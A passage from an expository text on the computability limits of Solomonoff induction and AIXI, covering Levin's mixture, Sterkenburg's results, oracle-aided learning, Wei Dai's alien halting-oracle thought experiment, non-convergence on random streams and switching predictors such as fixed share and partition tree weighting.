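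### Solomonoff and Levin's way around the argument

The direct way to meet the first demand is to mix over all computable measures. Solomonoff proposed such a mixture in 1964 and noted that it was not computable. To address this, Levin widened the class to all lower semicomputable semimeasures, which include those generated by machines that stop producing output.

A diagonal argument produces no contradiction when the list contains all programs, including those that stall, meaning they print a few symbols and then nothing more. The diagonal program is then on the list itself, perhaps as number 50. If it reaches its fiftieth symbol, it has to find the fiftieth symbol of program 50 and reverse it. But it is program 50, so it waits for its own output and stalls, as programs on this list are allowed to do.

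The wider class also has a member that dominates all the others, the universal mixture. A program can approximate the mixture from below by adding up lower approximations to more and more of its terms, so the total never decreases. The mixture is therefore lower semicomputable and belongs to the class it averages over, whereas a mixture over all computable measures is not itself a computable measure.

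This allows a defence of the universal mixture that assumes nothing about nature, by treating the members of the class as rival predictors instead of possible laws. The regret bound holds on every stream, so no rival can beat the mixture by more than a fixed number of bits. If the class contained every possible method of prediction, the mixture would succeed whenever any method does. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach had tried to justify induction this way. The defence is attractive because there is better reason to think our methods are computable than that the world is. As the statistician Mark Schervish remarked in 1985, nature is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians".

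### Why the predictions are harder to approximate than the mixture

A predictor has to supply conditional probabilities, and each of these is a ratio:

$$\xi(1 \mid x) = \frac{\xi(x1)}{\xi(x)}.$$

A program can approximate the numerator and denominator from below, but their ratio may rise or fall as the approximations improve. If the first approximations are 0.2 and 0.4, the ratio is 0.5. If the denominator then rises to 0.5, the ratio falls to 0.4, and if the numerator then rises to 0.3, the ratio rises to 0.6. Both approximations converge, so their ratio does too, which makes the predictions limit-computable.

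Sterkenburg proves that no other program can approximate the predictions from below either. If one could, another program could generate a stream as follows.

1. It considers longer and longer runs of 1s. For all of them in parallel, it approximates from below the probability that the mixture gives to a further 1, until one of these approximations exceeds 1/2.
2. It prints that run of 1s, followed by a 0.
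3. It goes back to the first step, now adding the runs of 1s to the end of everything printed so far, and continues in this way for ever.

Each search ends, because the symbols printed so far followed by endless 1s would be a computable stream, and the mixture's predictions converge on every computable stream. The whole output is therefore computable too, so the probabilities that the mixture gives to the output's symbols must approach 1. But the output contains infinitely many 0s, and each appears where the mixture gave a probability of more than 1/2 to a 1. This contradicts the convergence, so the predictions are not lower semicomputable.

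The proof relies on the fact that once an approximation from below exceeds 1/2, the true value does too. An approximation that only converges in the limit might exceed 1/2 and later fall back, so the program would have no way to determine when it was safe to print a 0. Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2017) uses Sterkenburg's proof in place of a longer one they published in 2015.

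The defence of the mixture as the best of all methods therefore fails. Its predictions are only limit-computable, so if it counts as a possible method, every limit-computable predictor should too, and the mixture is not the best of those.

The defence still fails if predictors can use a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program will halt. A program with this oracle could calculate every limit-computable quantity, including the universal mixture's predictions, and would detect every ordinary computable pattern. But a rival with the same oracle could run Putnam's construction against the mixture and correctly predict every symbol of a stream on which the mixture's predictions never converge. A stronger oracle, which decides whether programs that use the first oracle halt, allows the same construction one level higher. Sterkenburg concludes that no level in this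 series of oracles contains a predictor that is as good as every other predictor on that level.

### How much uncomputable power learning requires

A computable learner cannot detect every computable pattern, but we can ask how much outside help it would need to do so. In the standard version of this problem, which comes from Gold, a learner receives the values $f(0), f(1), f(2), \dots$ of a computable function $f$ on the whole numbers and must settle on a program that computes $f$.

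With a halting oracle, the learner can go through all programs in order and always conjecture the first one that gives the right value for every number so far. Without the oracle, it might wait forever for a program that never produces a value. The oracle identifies such programs, so the learner can skip them.

No computable learner can solve Gold's problem for all computable functions, but Adleman and Blum (1991), in *Inductive inference and unsolvability*, prove that the problem is strictly easier than the halting problem. They also prove that it has the same degree of unsolvability as two other problems, meaning that an oracle for any one of the three would let a program solve the other two. The first is to decide in the limit whether a given program produces a value for every input. The second is to decide in the limit whether a computable function, presented value by value, is nonzero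 infinitely often. For streams of 0s and 1s, this means deciding whether 1 occurs infinitely often, which an ideal learner can do whenever the stream is computable.

Two of the connections between these problems are easy to see.

- Suppose we could settle whether a computable stream contains infinitely many 1s. To test a program, run it on the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on in turn, writing a 1 each time it finishes an input and a 0 for every step in between. This stream is computable, and it contains infinitely many 1s exactly when the program produces a value for every input.
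- Suppose we could settle in the limit whether a program produces a value for every input. Then a learner could always conjecture the first program that currently passes this test and that no data have contradicted. Every wrong program ahead of the first correct one either fails the test in the end or gives a wrong value somewhere.

Adleman and Blum proved that an oracle lets a program learn all computable functions if and only if the oracle is "high", as Fortnow, Gasarch and colleagues report in *Extremes in the Degrees of Inferability*. An oracle is high exactly when a program using it can determine, in the limit, which programs produce a value for every input. Some high oracles are too weak to solve the halting problem.

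A learner that relies on the halting oracle must also be free to ask it infinitely many questions, even after finding the right program, because it has to keep checking its conjecture against new data. Fortnow and colleagues show that no oracle is strong enough if the number of questions is limited in advance.

### Two learnable classes with an unlearnable union

No computable learner can handle all computable functions, so each one must assume that the true function belongs to some smaller class. An ideal learner can combine any two such classes, because two countable lists of functions make one countable list. Lenore and Manuel Blum showed in 1975 that a computable learner cannot always do this, and Fortnow and colleagues give an example of two classes that no computable learner can combine.

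The first class contains the functions that are zero from some point on. A learner can conjecture that all values after the ones it has seen will be zero, and it is right once it has seen the last nonzero value. The second class contains the self-describing functions, in which one particular value, say $f(0)$, is the number of a program that computes the whole function. The learner outputs $f(0)$ as its answer and never revises it.

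Suppose a single computable learner $M$ could learn both classes. We can then write a program whose output $M$ fails to learn. A standard theorem of computability theory lets a program use its own number, so ours begins by printing that number as $f(0)$. It then tests two continuations, one with zeros forever and the other with a 1 followed by zeros forever. Both continuations belong to the first class, so $M$ must settle on a correct program for each. No single program is correct for both, so $M$ must change its current conjecture on at least one of them. Our program runs $M$ on longer and longer pieces of both continuations until it finds such a change, prints the symbols that lead to it, and repeats the process from there.

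The program prints forever, and the first value it prints is its own number, so its output is self-describing. But $M$ changes its conjecture infinitely often on this output, so $M$ does not learn it. Therefore no computable learner can learn both classes. Someone who builds a learner has to choose between the two assumptions, even though each assumption alone is enough for some computable learner to succeed.

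### What Bayesian updating costs a computable learner

Juhl's result shows that Bayesian updating does not reduce an ideal learner's ability to determine whether a hypothesis about a binary stream is true. This guarantee does not extend to computable learners. Daniel Osherson, Michael Stob and Scott Weinstein proved in 1988 that there is a learning problem that an uncomputable Bayesian and a computable non-Bayesian can each solve, but that no computable Bayesian can. Some programs do behave like Bayesians on this problem, but none of them solves it.

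The self-describing functions show how a prior can hinder learning. A learner that reads $f(0)$ identifies every one of them. A Bayesian with a computable prior must calculate the probability of every finite beginning, including beginnings that point to a program that later stalls. Such a prior cannot give positive probability to every self-describing function. For any such prior, a program can print its own number and then run Putnam's construction against the prior, adding a 0 or a 1 at each step, whichever the prior makes less likely. Its output is self-describing, but the prior probability of what it has printed shrinks towards zero. The Bayesian learner knows that the function is self-describing, but no computable prior can make full use of that knowledge.

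Belot (2024), in *Mechanical Turkeys*, reaches a more general conclusion about learners that extrapolate a binary stream from a countable family of possibilities. Computable Bayesians can, in a sense, imitate any computable learner, but as a result they cannot in general become highly confident of their predictions as the data grow, and they cannot use priors that contain all their relevant background knowledge. Martin and Osherson (1995), in *A note on the use of probabilities by mechanical learners*, find a similar gap when a learner has to discover whether a random sequence of heads and tails belongs to a given set. An ideal learner can succeed by computing the conditional probability that it does, but a computable learner should not use this method.

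### Where Solomonoff induction and AIXI stand

Leike and Hutter measure how far the ideals are from being computable with the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts questions by their logical form. A $\Sigma_1$ question asks whether there is a step at which something happens, such as a program halting. A $\Pi_1$ question asks whether something holds at every step. A $\Pi_2$ question asks whether, for every $n$, there is a step at which something happens, such as a program printing its $n$th symbol. A $\Sigma_2$ question asks whether there is an $n$ for which something holds at every step. Higher levels add more alternations between "for every" and "there is".

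A question is $\Delta_n$ if we can write it in both $\Sigma_n$ and $\Pi_n$ form. $\Delta_1$ means computable and $\Delta_2$ means limit-computable. A problem is hard for a level if a solution to it would solve every problem on that level. Leike and Hutter classify a probability by asking whether it exceeds a given fraction.

| What we want to compute | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a string under the universal mixture | $\Sigma_1$ | not $\Delta_1$ |
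| Probability of the next symbols under the universal mixture | $\Delta_2$ | neither $\Sigma_1$ nor $\Pi_1$ |
| Best policy in a known computable environment (AIμ) | $\Delta_2$ | none given |
| Near-optimal policy in such an environment | $\Delta_1$ | none needed |
| AIXI | $\Delta_3$ | $\Sigma_1$-hard |
| Near-optimal AIXI | $\Delta_2$ | $\Sigma_1$-hard |
| AIXI with Hutter's original definition of value | $\Delta_4$ | $\Pi_2$-hard |
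| Near-optimal version of the same agent | $\Delta_3$ | $\Pi_2$-hard |

AIXI is not computable for any reference machine, whereas the hardness results for it hold for particular ones. The proof is a diagonal argument about actions. If AIXI's policy were computable, there would also be a computable environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent follows that policy, and a reward of 1 forever after its first departure. This environment would have some positive weight in the mixture, say 1/1000, so departing from the policy would always have an expected reward of at least 1/1000. But AIXI learns to predict the results of its own actions, so the future reward it expects from continuing to follow the policy would fall towards 0. Eventually AIXI would have to prefer an action other than the one it takes, which is impossible.

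Exact optimality is harder to compute than near-optimality because of ties. If two actions differ in value, good enough approximations will eventually show which is better. If they have the same value, their estimates may keep changing order, and a program that always picks the action with the higher current estimate may never settle on one. A program that only needs to be near-optimal can avoid this by ignoring small differences. Near-optimal AIXI is therefore limit-computable, but it is still not computable. For one reference machine, Leike and Hutter prove that any policy whose value is always within 1/9 of the best would solve the halting problem.

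In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) conclude that AIXI itself is not limit-computable. Their strict proof covers Hutter's original definition, which values a policy on the condition that the environment never stops producing observations. They recommend defining value as expected reward instead, which lowers the agent's place in the hierarchy. Under that definition, their upper bound for exact AIXI is one level above limit-computable, and their lower bound shows only that exact AIXI is at least as hard as the halting problem.

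A similar trade-off arises inside the mixture. We can get a true probability measure by removing the programs that stall and rescaling the rest. But this requires knowing which programs print forever, and for some reference machines the resulting probabilities are not limit-computable. Semimeasures are awkward, but they allow a program to approximate the theory's predictions.

### The ideal as a gold standard

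Defenders of Solomonoff induction accept that nobody can run it. Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that it could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems", and Leike and Hutter use the same phrase in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015). On this view, a program can approximate the ideal by limiting how long its hypotheses can be and how many steps each one runs. As these limits rise, the program's predictions approach those of the universal mixture. Leike and Hutter therefore require an ideal agent to be limit-computable, because otherwise no ordinary program could approach it and it would be useless as a guide to practice.

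Sterkenburg replies that the approximations lack the property that was supposed to make the ideal worth approximating. To make a prediction, we have to stop the calculation at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction yields a computable stream on which it fails. If no program can decide, we have no method that anyone can follow. The comparison with exhaustive search in chess is misleading because a large enough computer could search the whole game and play perfectly, whereas no finite amount of computation turns an approximation of the universal mixture into a universal predictor.

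The ideal also gives us no reason to prefer one approximation over another. Sterkenburg notes that for any computable predictor, we can choose a reference machine and limits on computation that make the predictor count as an approximation. A reason to prefer one machine has to come from outside the theory, and Sven Neth argued in 2023 that this leaves the theory's defenders with a dilemma. The universal mixture also isn't clearly the best balance between Putnam's two demands. Anyone willing to give up computable predictions could use the plain mixture over all computable measures, which also detects every computable pattern and has no missing probability to explain.

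Sterkenburg thinks all that remains of the gold standard is the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible, which he considers too thin to need so much mathematics. But the advice does have some content, since a mixture over a computable list of computable measures keeps its regret bound against every hypothesis on the list. If we scale down the existing weights to make room for a new hypothesis with a weight of 1/1024, the bounds against the others grow by less than 0.002 bits each, and the larger drawback is the extra computing time.

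But somebody still has to choose what goes on a longer list, and the guarantee covers only what is on it. Sterkenburg concludes that every method we can run depends on restrictive assumptions, so we should ask what kinds of data those assumptions are appropriate for.

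## Prediction and action in a world that is not computable

Even for a learner that could run the universal mixture, the convergence theorem applies only if some computable measure generates the data stream, and this may be false.

Chance alone does not make the computability assumption false, because the mixture only has to learn the probabilities. A fair coin is a computable measure, although it will almost certainly produce a stream that no program can print, since there are only countably many computable streams and the coin gives each of them probability zero. A world with irreducible quantum chance can therefore satisfy the assumption, provided that a program can calculate the probabilities. The assumption fails if no program can, for example if a physical process deterministically prints an uncomputable stream.

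### Three uncomputable streams

Number all programs, and let the $n$th symbol be 1 if program $n$ halts and 0 if it runs forever. No program can print this stream, but it contains little information, because if we know that exactly $k$ of the first $n$ programs halt, we can run all $n$ in parallel until $k$ have halted and conclude that the others never will.

Each pair of numbers $n$ and $k$ therefore gives a hypothesis: find the first $n$ answers in this way, print them, and then print 0s forever. With the correct $k$, the hypothesis makes no mistake in the first $n$ symbols. By the regret bound, the mixture's total log loss on them is at most the length of the hypothesis's description:

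$$-\log_2 \xi(x_1 \dots x_n) \le K(n,k) + c,$$

where the constant $c$ does not depend on $n$. For a million symbols, $n$ and $k$ take about 20 binary digits each. The loss is thus at most about 40 bits, plus some overhead for marking where the first number ends and for the constant. A coin-flipper would lose a million bits. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, use the general bound that $K(n)$ is at most $2\log_2 n$ plus a constant. Two numbers no larger than $n$ therefore never need more than about $4\log_2 n$ bits, which confirms that the loss grows only logarithmically.

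Each wrong guess adds at least one bit to the mixture's loss, so apart from the constant, the mixture guesses wrong only a few dozen times in the first million symbols. Its total loss would stay below a fixed limit on a computable stream, but here it grows without limit because no program prints this stream, and the mixture gives positive probability to a whole infinite stream only if some program prints it.

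The second stream, the binary digits of Chaitin's constant $\Omega$, encodes the same information in far fewer bits. $\Omega$ is the probability that the reference machine halts if we choose its program by flipping coins. Suppose we know the first 20 digits. We can run all programs in parallel, add $2^{-|p|}$ for each program $p$ that halts, and stop when the total reaches the number those digits give. Any program of up to 20 bits that is still running will never halt, because it would add at least $2^{-20}$ and push the total above $\Omega$.

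This makes the digits incompressible. If a program much shorter than $n$ bits could print the first $n$ digits, a slightly longer program could use them to find everything that programs of up to $n$ bits print, and then print something else. But this second program would also be shorter than $n$ bits, so its output would have to differ from itself, which is a contradiction.

On such a stream the mixture does no better than guessing. Hutter and Muchnik use Levin's definition of randomness, which is equivalent to an earlier one by Per Martin-Löf. A stream is random relative to a measure $\mu$ if, for some constant $c$, the mixture never gives any initial segment of the stream more than $c$ times the probability that $\mu$ gives it. The digits of $\Omega$ are random relative to a fair coin, so the mixture's loss on the first $n$ digits stays within a constant of $n$ bits.

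If a second device repeats each digit the first one prints, the hypothesis that one device flips a coin and the other copies the result is computable and short. The mixture cannot predict the first device's digits, but it learns that the second device copies them. When each device has printed 1,000 digits, the mixture has therefore lost at most 1,000 bits plus a constant, instead of 2,000.

We get the third stream by running Putnam's construction against the mixture itself, always adding the symbol that the mixture considers less likely. Every best guess is then wrong, and every symbol costs at least one bit. But the fair coin is also on the mixture's list, with some weight $w$, so

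$$n \le -\log_2 \xi(x_1 \dots x_n) \le n + \log_2(1/w).$$

If $w$ is 1/2, the mixture loses at most one bit more than a coin-flipper over the entire infinite stream. Its probabilities therefore approach 1/2, although they always favour the wrong symbol. This stream is also random by Levin's definition, so no computable test can distinguish it from coin flips.

### The aliens' black box

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagines that aliens offer to sell us black boxes that solve the halting problem, answering one query per hour. Scientists test a free sample and find no evidence against the claim. Many people want to buy the boxes, but the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud uses a universal prior, which assigns zero probability to such a box existing. The AI attributes the sample's record to luck and blocks the sale. Dai concludes that the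 formal theory does not fully capture our intuitive idea of induction, since evidence could persuade people that uncomputable phenomena exist.

The universal mixture would favour a computable explanation of the record over luck. The luck hypothesis treats each answer as a coin flip, so it gives each one probability 1/2. Another hypothesis is that the box runs each program for some enormous but computable number of steps, and answers "never halts" if the program is still running. Suppose this hypothesis takes 30 more bits to describe than the coin does, and fits all the answers so far. After 50 answers, or about two days, the odds favour it over luck by $2^{20}$, about a million to one. The agent would expect the next answer to be right as well, but it has no hypothesis on which the box is right about every program. Whatever the limit on the number of steps, some program halts later, and if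 the agent sees the box answer correctly about that program, it has to move to a hypothesis with a higher limit.

People would also have trouble confirming the aliens' claim, because no program can settle in the limit whether a box is a perfect halting oracle. Suppose one could. Given the true answers, it would output "yes" from some time $n$ on, and given any other list of answers, it would output "no" at some time after $n$. A second program could discard each list on which the first outputs "no" after time $n$. Eventually all the remaining lists would agree on the first answer, then on the second, and so on, so the second program would solve the halting problem. People whose reasoning is computable may come to believe, correctly, that the box is an oracle, but they have no method guaranteed to reach the right verdict about every such box.

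### Arguments against any formal prior

Dai also considered more powerful priors. If the hypotheses are programs that can consult a halting oracle, the prior still gives zero probability to a device that solves the halting problem for those programs. Another prior could weight hypotheses by the length of their descriptions in the language of set theory. It would give nonzero probability to far more devices, but not to one that decides the truth of every statement in set theory.

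Dai (2012), in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, bases the general argument on Alfred Tarski's theorem that no formula in a sufficiently strong formal language can define which statements of that language are true. A prior over descriptions in such a language therefore contains no description of a device that always reports the truth about the language's statements. If aliens claimed to have such a device, the prior would assign their claim zero probability, whereas Dai would assign it a small positive probability.

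*Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (Dai, 2009) gives a second argument, which does not involve aliens. Take any probability distribution $P$ over the whole numbers, and let $x$ be the smallest number to which $P$ gives a probability below $1/(3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3)$. Here $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3$ is a tower of more than seven trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below it. This definition of $x$ is short, so a prior that favours short descriptions should give $x$ a probability far above $1/(3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3)$. But $P$ gives $x$ less than that by definition, whichever distribution we chose. The paper also states the argument in terms of dominance. For each $n$, a rival distribution gives probability $1/3^n$ to the smallest number to which $P$ gives less than $1/(3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow n)$. $P$ does not dominate this rival, because no fixed positive fraction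 of the rival's probability is small enough to stay below $P$'s for every number.

Commenters objected that the description of $x$ is short only for somebody who already has $P$, and $P$ may be complicated. Another objection was that if $P$ is uncomputable, the description is not a program that prints $x$, so there is no reason for Solomonoff induction to count it. Dai replied that some unknown physics might allow a device to find $x$ and show it to us.

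One commenter objected to the Tarski version, arguing that a device could not report every truth about a universe that contains it, because we could ask it whether it will answer "no" to that very question. Dai replied that the device only reports truths about a particular logic, and the universe could be richer than that logic. Another commenter accepted that every formal prior has such gaps and saw no better option than treating the resulting streams as random.

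This last response fits the mathematics. Like Putnam's proof, both arguments start from a given prior and define something outside it. They show that no formal prior can give positive weight to everything we could describe once we have that prior. They do not identify a better prior, because the same arguments would apply to any other formal prior.

### What a computable rival could gain

In the 2009 discussion, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied by defending the mixture's hypotheses as rival predictors instead of possible laws. These predictors include people who believe in uncomputable physics, if their reasoning is computable, so the regret bound limits their total advantage over the mixture on any stream. Dai agreed that a computable human could not beat the mixture at prediction by believing in uncomputable physics.

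But Dai asked what would happen if people added a hypercomputer to their own thinking. If they only read its answers, the reply still works, because the answers become part of the data and the mixture can use them too. A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* describes how to use the aliens' box to predict when programs will halt. If the box's answer is that a program runs forever, the strategy gives it no chance of halting at any step. Otherwise, it gives the program a small chance at each step. The strategy also includes a fallback in case the box is unreliable. A program can follow this strategy, so the mixture includes that program and will predict nearly as well. The reply fails only if the rule that turns data into predictions is uncomputable.

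The guarantee also concerns only total loss. Sterkenburg notes that the mixture need not converge to the correct predictions on every stream where some computable predictor does. A predictor can approach certainty so slowly that its total loss is infinite. The mixture could then stay within a constant of that loss and never stop making occasional bad predictions.

### Betting, and the price of an oracle

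Good predictions need not lead to good decisions. An agent that uses the mixture to bet one unit at even odds on each symbol of the third stream loses every bet. Yudkowsky compares this to an environment that always puts the tiger behind the door the agent is about to open. The rule "always bet on 0" wins about half the time because the stream is random, so its lead over the agent grows without limit, even though its advantage in log loss stays below a constant.

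The agent loses so much because it bets even when it sees almost no advantage. If the mixture gives the arriving symbol a probability of $1/2 - \varepsilon_t$, the agent expects to gain at most $2\varepsilon_t$ from the bet. The limit on log loss implies that

$$\sum_t 2\varepsilon_t \le \ln(1/w).$$

With $w = 1/2$, its expected gains from all the bets are at most 0.69 units in total. A fee of 0.01 units per bet would therefore make it stop after at most 69 bets. The example shows that the regret bound does not extend to decisions, but the damage depends on an adversary and on bets that are free to place.

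Dai looked for a more natural case, using the fact that people can sometimes prove one choice is better than another without being able to calculate the value of either. The busy beaver number $BB(n)$ is the longest time that any halting Turing machine with $n$ states can run, and it grows faster than any computable function. In Dai's game, the stream consists of runs of 1s with lengths $BB(1)$, $BB(2)$, $BB(4)$ and so on, each followed by a 0. A bet on 1 always pays $2^{-100}$, while a bet on 0 pays 1 if the next symbol is 0 and nothing otherwise. A person can work out that 0s soon become so rare that it is best to keep betting on 1. In every run, an agent that uses the mixture makes the mistake of betting on 0 whenever it gives 0 a probability above $2^{-100}$, for example when the current run is exactly twice as long as the last one.

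But the agent loses little from these mistakes. Dai estimates that they occur only at points that take fewer than 100 bits to specify given the earlier data. There are fewer than $2^{100}$ such points in a run, so the agent gives up less than one unit per run, while it collects an astronomical sum from its other bets. Dai replaces the busy beaver numbers with a slower-growing sequence so that the mistakes stay frequent. But each number in that sequence is the smallest one that takes more than 100 bits to specify from the earlier ones, so the 0s again never appear where the agent expects them.

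How much an agent like AIXI would pay for the aliens' box depends on whether it can test the box first. With the free sample, it comes to expect correct answers and would pay almost as much as someone who believes in oracles, at least for uses where it expects the computable imitation to work equally well. Without the sample, it may never learn whether the box works, and buying it is like pressing button B in the earlier example. An agent that gives too little weight to the possibility that the box works, or discounts the future too steeply, never buys it. If the box does work, that agent earns less at every step than a neighbour who trusts the aliens.

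The regret bound does not apply to this difference, because it compares two predictors on the same data, while the buyer and the non-buyer see different data. An agent can miss out this way in a computable world too. But in an uncomputable world, the agent is also no longer guaranteed to estimate the value of its own policy correctly.

### Random streams on which the mixture does not converge

The convergence theorem holds with probability 1, so the mixture may fail to converge on some streams. Hutter and Muchnik proved that, for some universal mixtures, these exceptions include random streams, even when the true measure is that of a fair coin. Researchers had hoped that the mixture would converge on every random stream.

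The proof constructs a stream $\alpha$ that is roughly the first random stream in alphabetical order. The $n$th symbol is 0 unless the mixture gives the string ending in that 0 a probability above $2^{-n}$. The proof then defines a semimeasure $\nu$ that spreads its probability evenly over the streams that come before $\alpha$. Wherever $\alpha$ continues with a 0, a 1 would give a string that comes after $\alpha$, so $\nu$ predicts the 0 with certainty.

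An average that gives $\nu$ a weight of 8/9 and the original mixture 1/9 still dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure. But whenever the next two symbols of $\alpha$ are 01, this average gives the 0 a probability of at least 2/3, instead of the coin's 1/2. This happens at about a quarter of all positions, so the predictions never converge to 1/2. The average predicts better than the coin at those positions, but because $\alpha$ is random, its total gain over the coin is bounded, and it must lose nearly all of these gains elsewhere.

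Choosing different weights does not solve the problem. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture*, prove that every universal mixture fails on some random stream. On the stream in their proof, the mixture's probabilities for 0 and 1 keep adding up to less than 1 by at least a fixed amount, as though the data might stop. Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, shows that these failures occur not only for the fair coin but also for other computable measures that satisfy a boundedness condition.

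If a coin produces the data, these streams have probability zero and can be ignored. Lattimore and Hutter also report that the mixture converges on every stream that remains random even to someone with a halting oracle. But a physical process with access to such an oracle could print $\alpha$, so the failure matters more in an uncomputable world. Hutter and Muchnik found a different semimeasure that converges on every random stream of every computable measure. It does not dominate all lower semicomputable semimeasures, and nobody knows how fast it converges.

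### Whether physics is computable

*Understanding and justifying Solomonoff induction* (2014), an online dialogue, gives reasons to think that our universe is computable. Computer simulations match reality well wherever we have enough computing power. Gravity, electromagnetism and the chemistry of cells all seem at least approximately computable, and nobody has found evidence of a physical oracle. The sceptic in the dialogue answers that we may have failed to recognize one. It would also be circular to reject oracles because they make the laws of physics less simple, since the preference for simplicity is what the argument is meant to justify. Sterkenburg considers the claim that nature is computable hard to evaluate.

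Physicists also describe nature with real numbers, most of which are uncomputable, but this need not cause much trouble. If a coin lands heads with a probability that no program can calculate, a computable predictor can still estimate that probability from the tosses so far. By a standard bound that Lattimore and Hutter use, over $n$ tosses it loses only about $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 n + 1$ bits more than a predictor that is given the probability, or about 11 bits in a million tosses. The universal mixture does as well up to a constant. An uncomputable constant in a law of nature is therefore much less harmful than a process that prints a new uncomputable digit at every step.

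Data alone cannot establish whether an uncomputable process exists, because every finite record has both a computable continuation and an uncomputable one. Alexander's theorem implies that if every data stream is possible, no learner can settle in the limit whether its stream is computable, even if the learner can use uncomputable methods.

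## The assumptions that the world's law is fixed and that mistakes can be repaired

The convergence theorem requires one computable measure to govern the whole data stream, but that measure can describe laws that change over time. For example, a single measure can describe a sequence of five 1s followed by 0s forever, or a coin that lands heads 90% of the time for its first million tosses and 10% of the time afterwards.

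### What "stationary" means

Statisticians call a process stationary if each pattern of symbols has the same probability at every position in the stream. Repeated flips of a fair coin are stationary, but a stream of five 1s followed by only 0s is not, because the pattern 11 is certain at the first position and impossible at the tenth. Methods that predict from past frequencies usually need stationarity or something close to it.

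Solomonoff induction and AIXI do not need the right answer to stay the same over time. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give the example of an environment that rewards an agent only for correctly saying whether the number of the latest step is prime or composite. The right answer keeps changing under a fixed rule.

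The changes may even be random. Suppose that before each toss there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone swaps a coin that favours heads for one that favours tails, or the reverse. A single computable measure still describes the whole process, so the mixture's predictions approach those of an observer who knows how the swaps work. That observer also predicts badly just after a swap, but nobody with the same data could do better.

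Assuming that the world's law is fixed therefore adds little to assuming that it is computable. The fixed-law assumption fails only when no program can calculate how the law changes, or how likely each change is. But even a computable law is harder to learn if it contains many changes.

### The price of unpredictable change

Consider a stream that alternates between runs of 0s and runs of 1s and switches 1,000 times in a million steps. A rival that knows the switch times in advance predicts every symbol and loses nothing. To name one time takes about 20 bits, so a list of 1,000 takes about 19,900. The order of the list doesn't matter, which saves about 8,500 bits:

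$$\log_2 \binom{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000} \approx 11{,}400 \text{ bits}.$$

The regret bound implies that the universal mixture loses at most this much, plus some overhead for the program that reads the list. No predictor can guarantee a loss below 11,400 bits, because the probabilities it gives to the possible streams of this kind sum to at most 1. At least one stream therefore gets no more than an equal share, and the predictor loses at least that many bits on it.

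| Switches in a million steps | Bits needed to name them | Bits per switch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 178 | 17.8 |
| 1,000 | 11,400 | 11.4 |
| 100,000 | 469,000 | 4.7 |
| 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 2.0 |

With 500,000 switches, the price reaches one bit per step, and the stream is as hard to predict as a fair coin.

If each regime is a coin with an unknown bias, the predictor also has to learn the biases. This adds at most about 6 bits per coin over 1,000 tosses. The total for 1,000 changes is then about 17,400 bits, or 0.017 bits per step.

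If the changes stop, nothing more is added to this sum. If they follow a simple rule, such as one change every 1,000 steps, a short program replaces the whole list of change times. But if they never stop and follow no rule, each one adds about 17 bits to the predictor's regret, so the total grows without limit. This happens even though each change is easy to learn. When a coin switches from 90% heads to 10%, for example, a dozen tosses usually make it obvious. The regret per step still tends to zero if the changes become rare enough.

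A learner may be unable to find out whether the world's law ever stops changing. This question is equivalent to asking whether some symbol occurs infinitely often in a stream, and no learner can settle that if every stream is possible.

### Predictors built to switch

The universal mixture needs no special design for change because it already includes every computable switching predictor, but a predictor that can actually be run does need such a design. Suppose a Bayesian learner has only two hypotheses, a coin with 90% heads and a coin with 10% heads. After 900 heads in 1,000 tosses, the odds favour the first by $9^{800}$ to 1. If the coin then changes to 10% heads, the learner needs about another 1,000 tosses to bring the odds back to even. Over those tosses it loses about 2,500 bits more than a predictor that switched hypotheses when the coin changed.

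Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, solve this problem with a method called fixed share, which keeps one weight for each hypothesis, or "expert". After each Bayesian update, the method takes a small fixed fraction of each expert's weight and divides it among the others. With a fraction of 1/1,000, the second coin always keeps at least about a thousandth of the total weight, so after a change it catches up in about four tosses instead of 1,000. The method is equivalent to a Bayesian mixture over all sequences of experts, in which the active expert changes with probability 1/1,000 at each step. Its extra loss over the best sequence is about the number of bits needed to describe that sequence. For 1,000 changes in a million steps, this is again 11,400 bits to specify when the changes happen, plus the bits needed to name each new expert.

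Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms* shows how to tune the fraction automatically, so that nobody has to choose it. The extra loss is the same as for estimating the bias of a coin, about 11 bits in a million steps, but the memory required grows with the length of the stream. Koolen and de Rooij's *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) describes methods that need no such setting, including one for changes that come in clusters and one for gradual drift, where each expert is usually followed by a similar one.

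Fixed share needs a list of experts. Partition tree weighting, which Veness, White and colleagues (2012) introduced in a paper of that name, instead takes a single learning method $\rho$ and restarts it at different times. Half the weight goes to the hypothesis that one regime covers the whole stretch of data. The other half goes to a split in the middle, after which the same rule applies to each half separately:

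$$P_d(x) = \tfrac12\,\rho(x) + \tfrac12\,P_{d-1}(\text{first half})\,P_{d-1}(\text{second half}).$$

Here $d$ is the number of halvings still allowed. Even for 32 steps, this averages over 458,330 ways of dividing up the data, but the recursion takes little compute. Its memory use grows only with the logarithm of the stream's length.

A change that does not fall on a midpoint requires several blocks. In a stream of eight symbols, a change after the fifth gives the blocks 1–4, 5, 6 and 7–8. In a million steps, one change can require up to 21 blocks, and for 1,000 coin regimes the guarantee of Veness and colleagues allows a regret of about 122,000 bits, seven times the number needed to describe the changes directly. The method did better in practice. On artificial data with few changes, it beat the other methods they tested. When they added it to an existing compression program, it reduced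 one file of geophysical data from 4.38 to 4.20 bits per byte but made no difference to a typical book.

### Stationary processes that need not be computable

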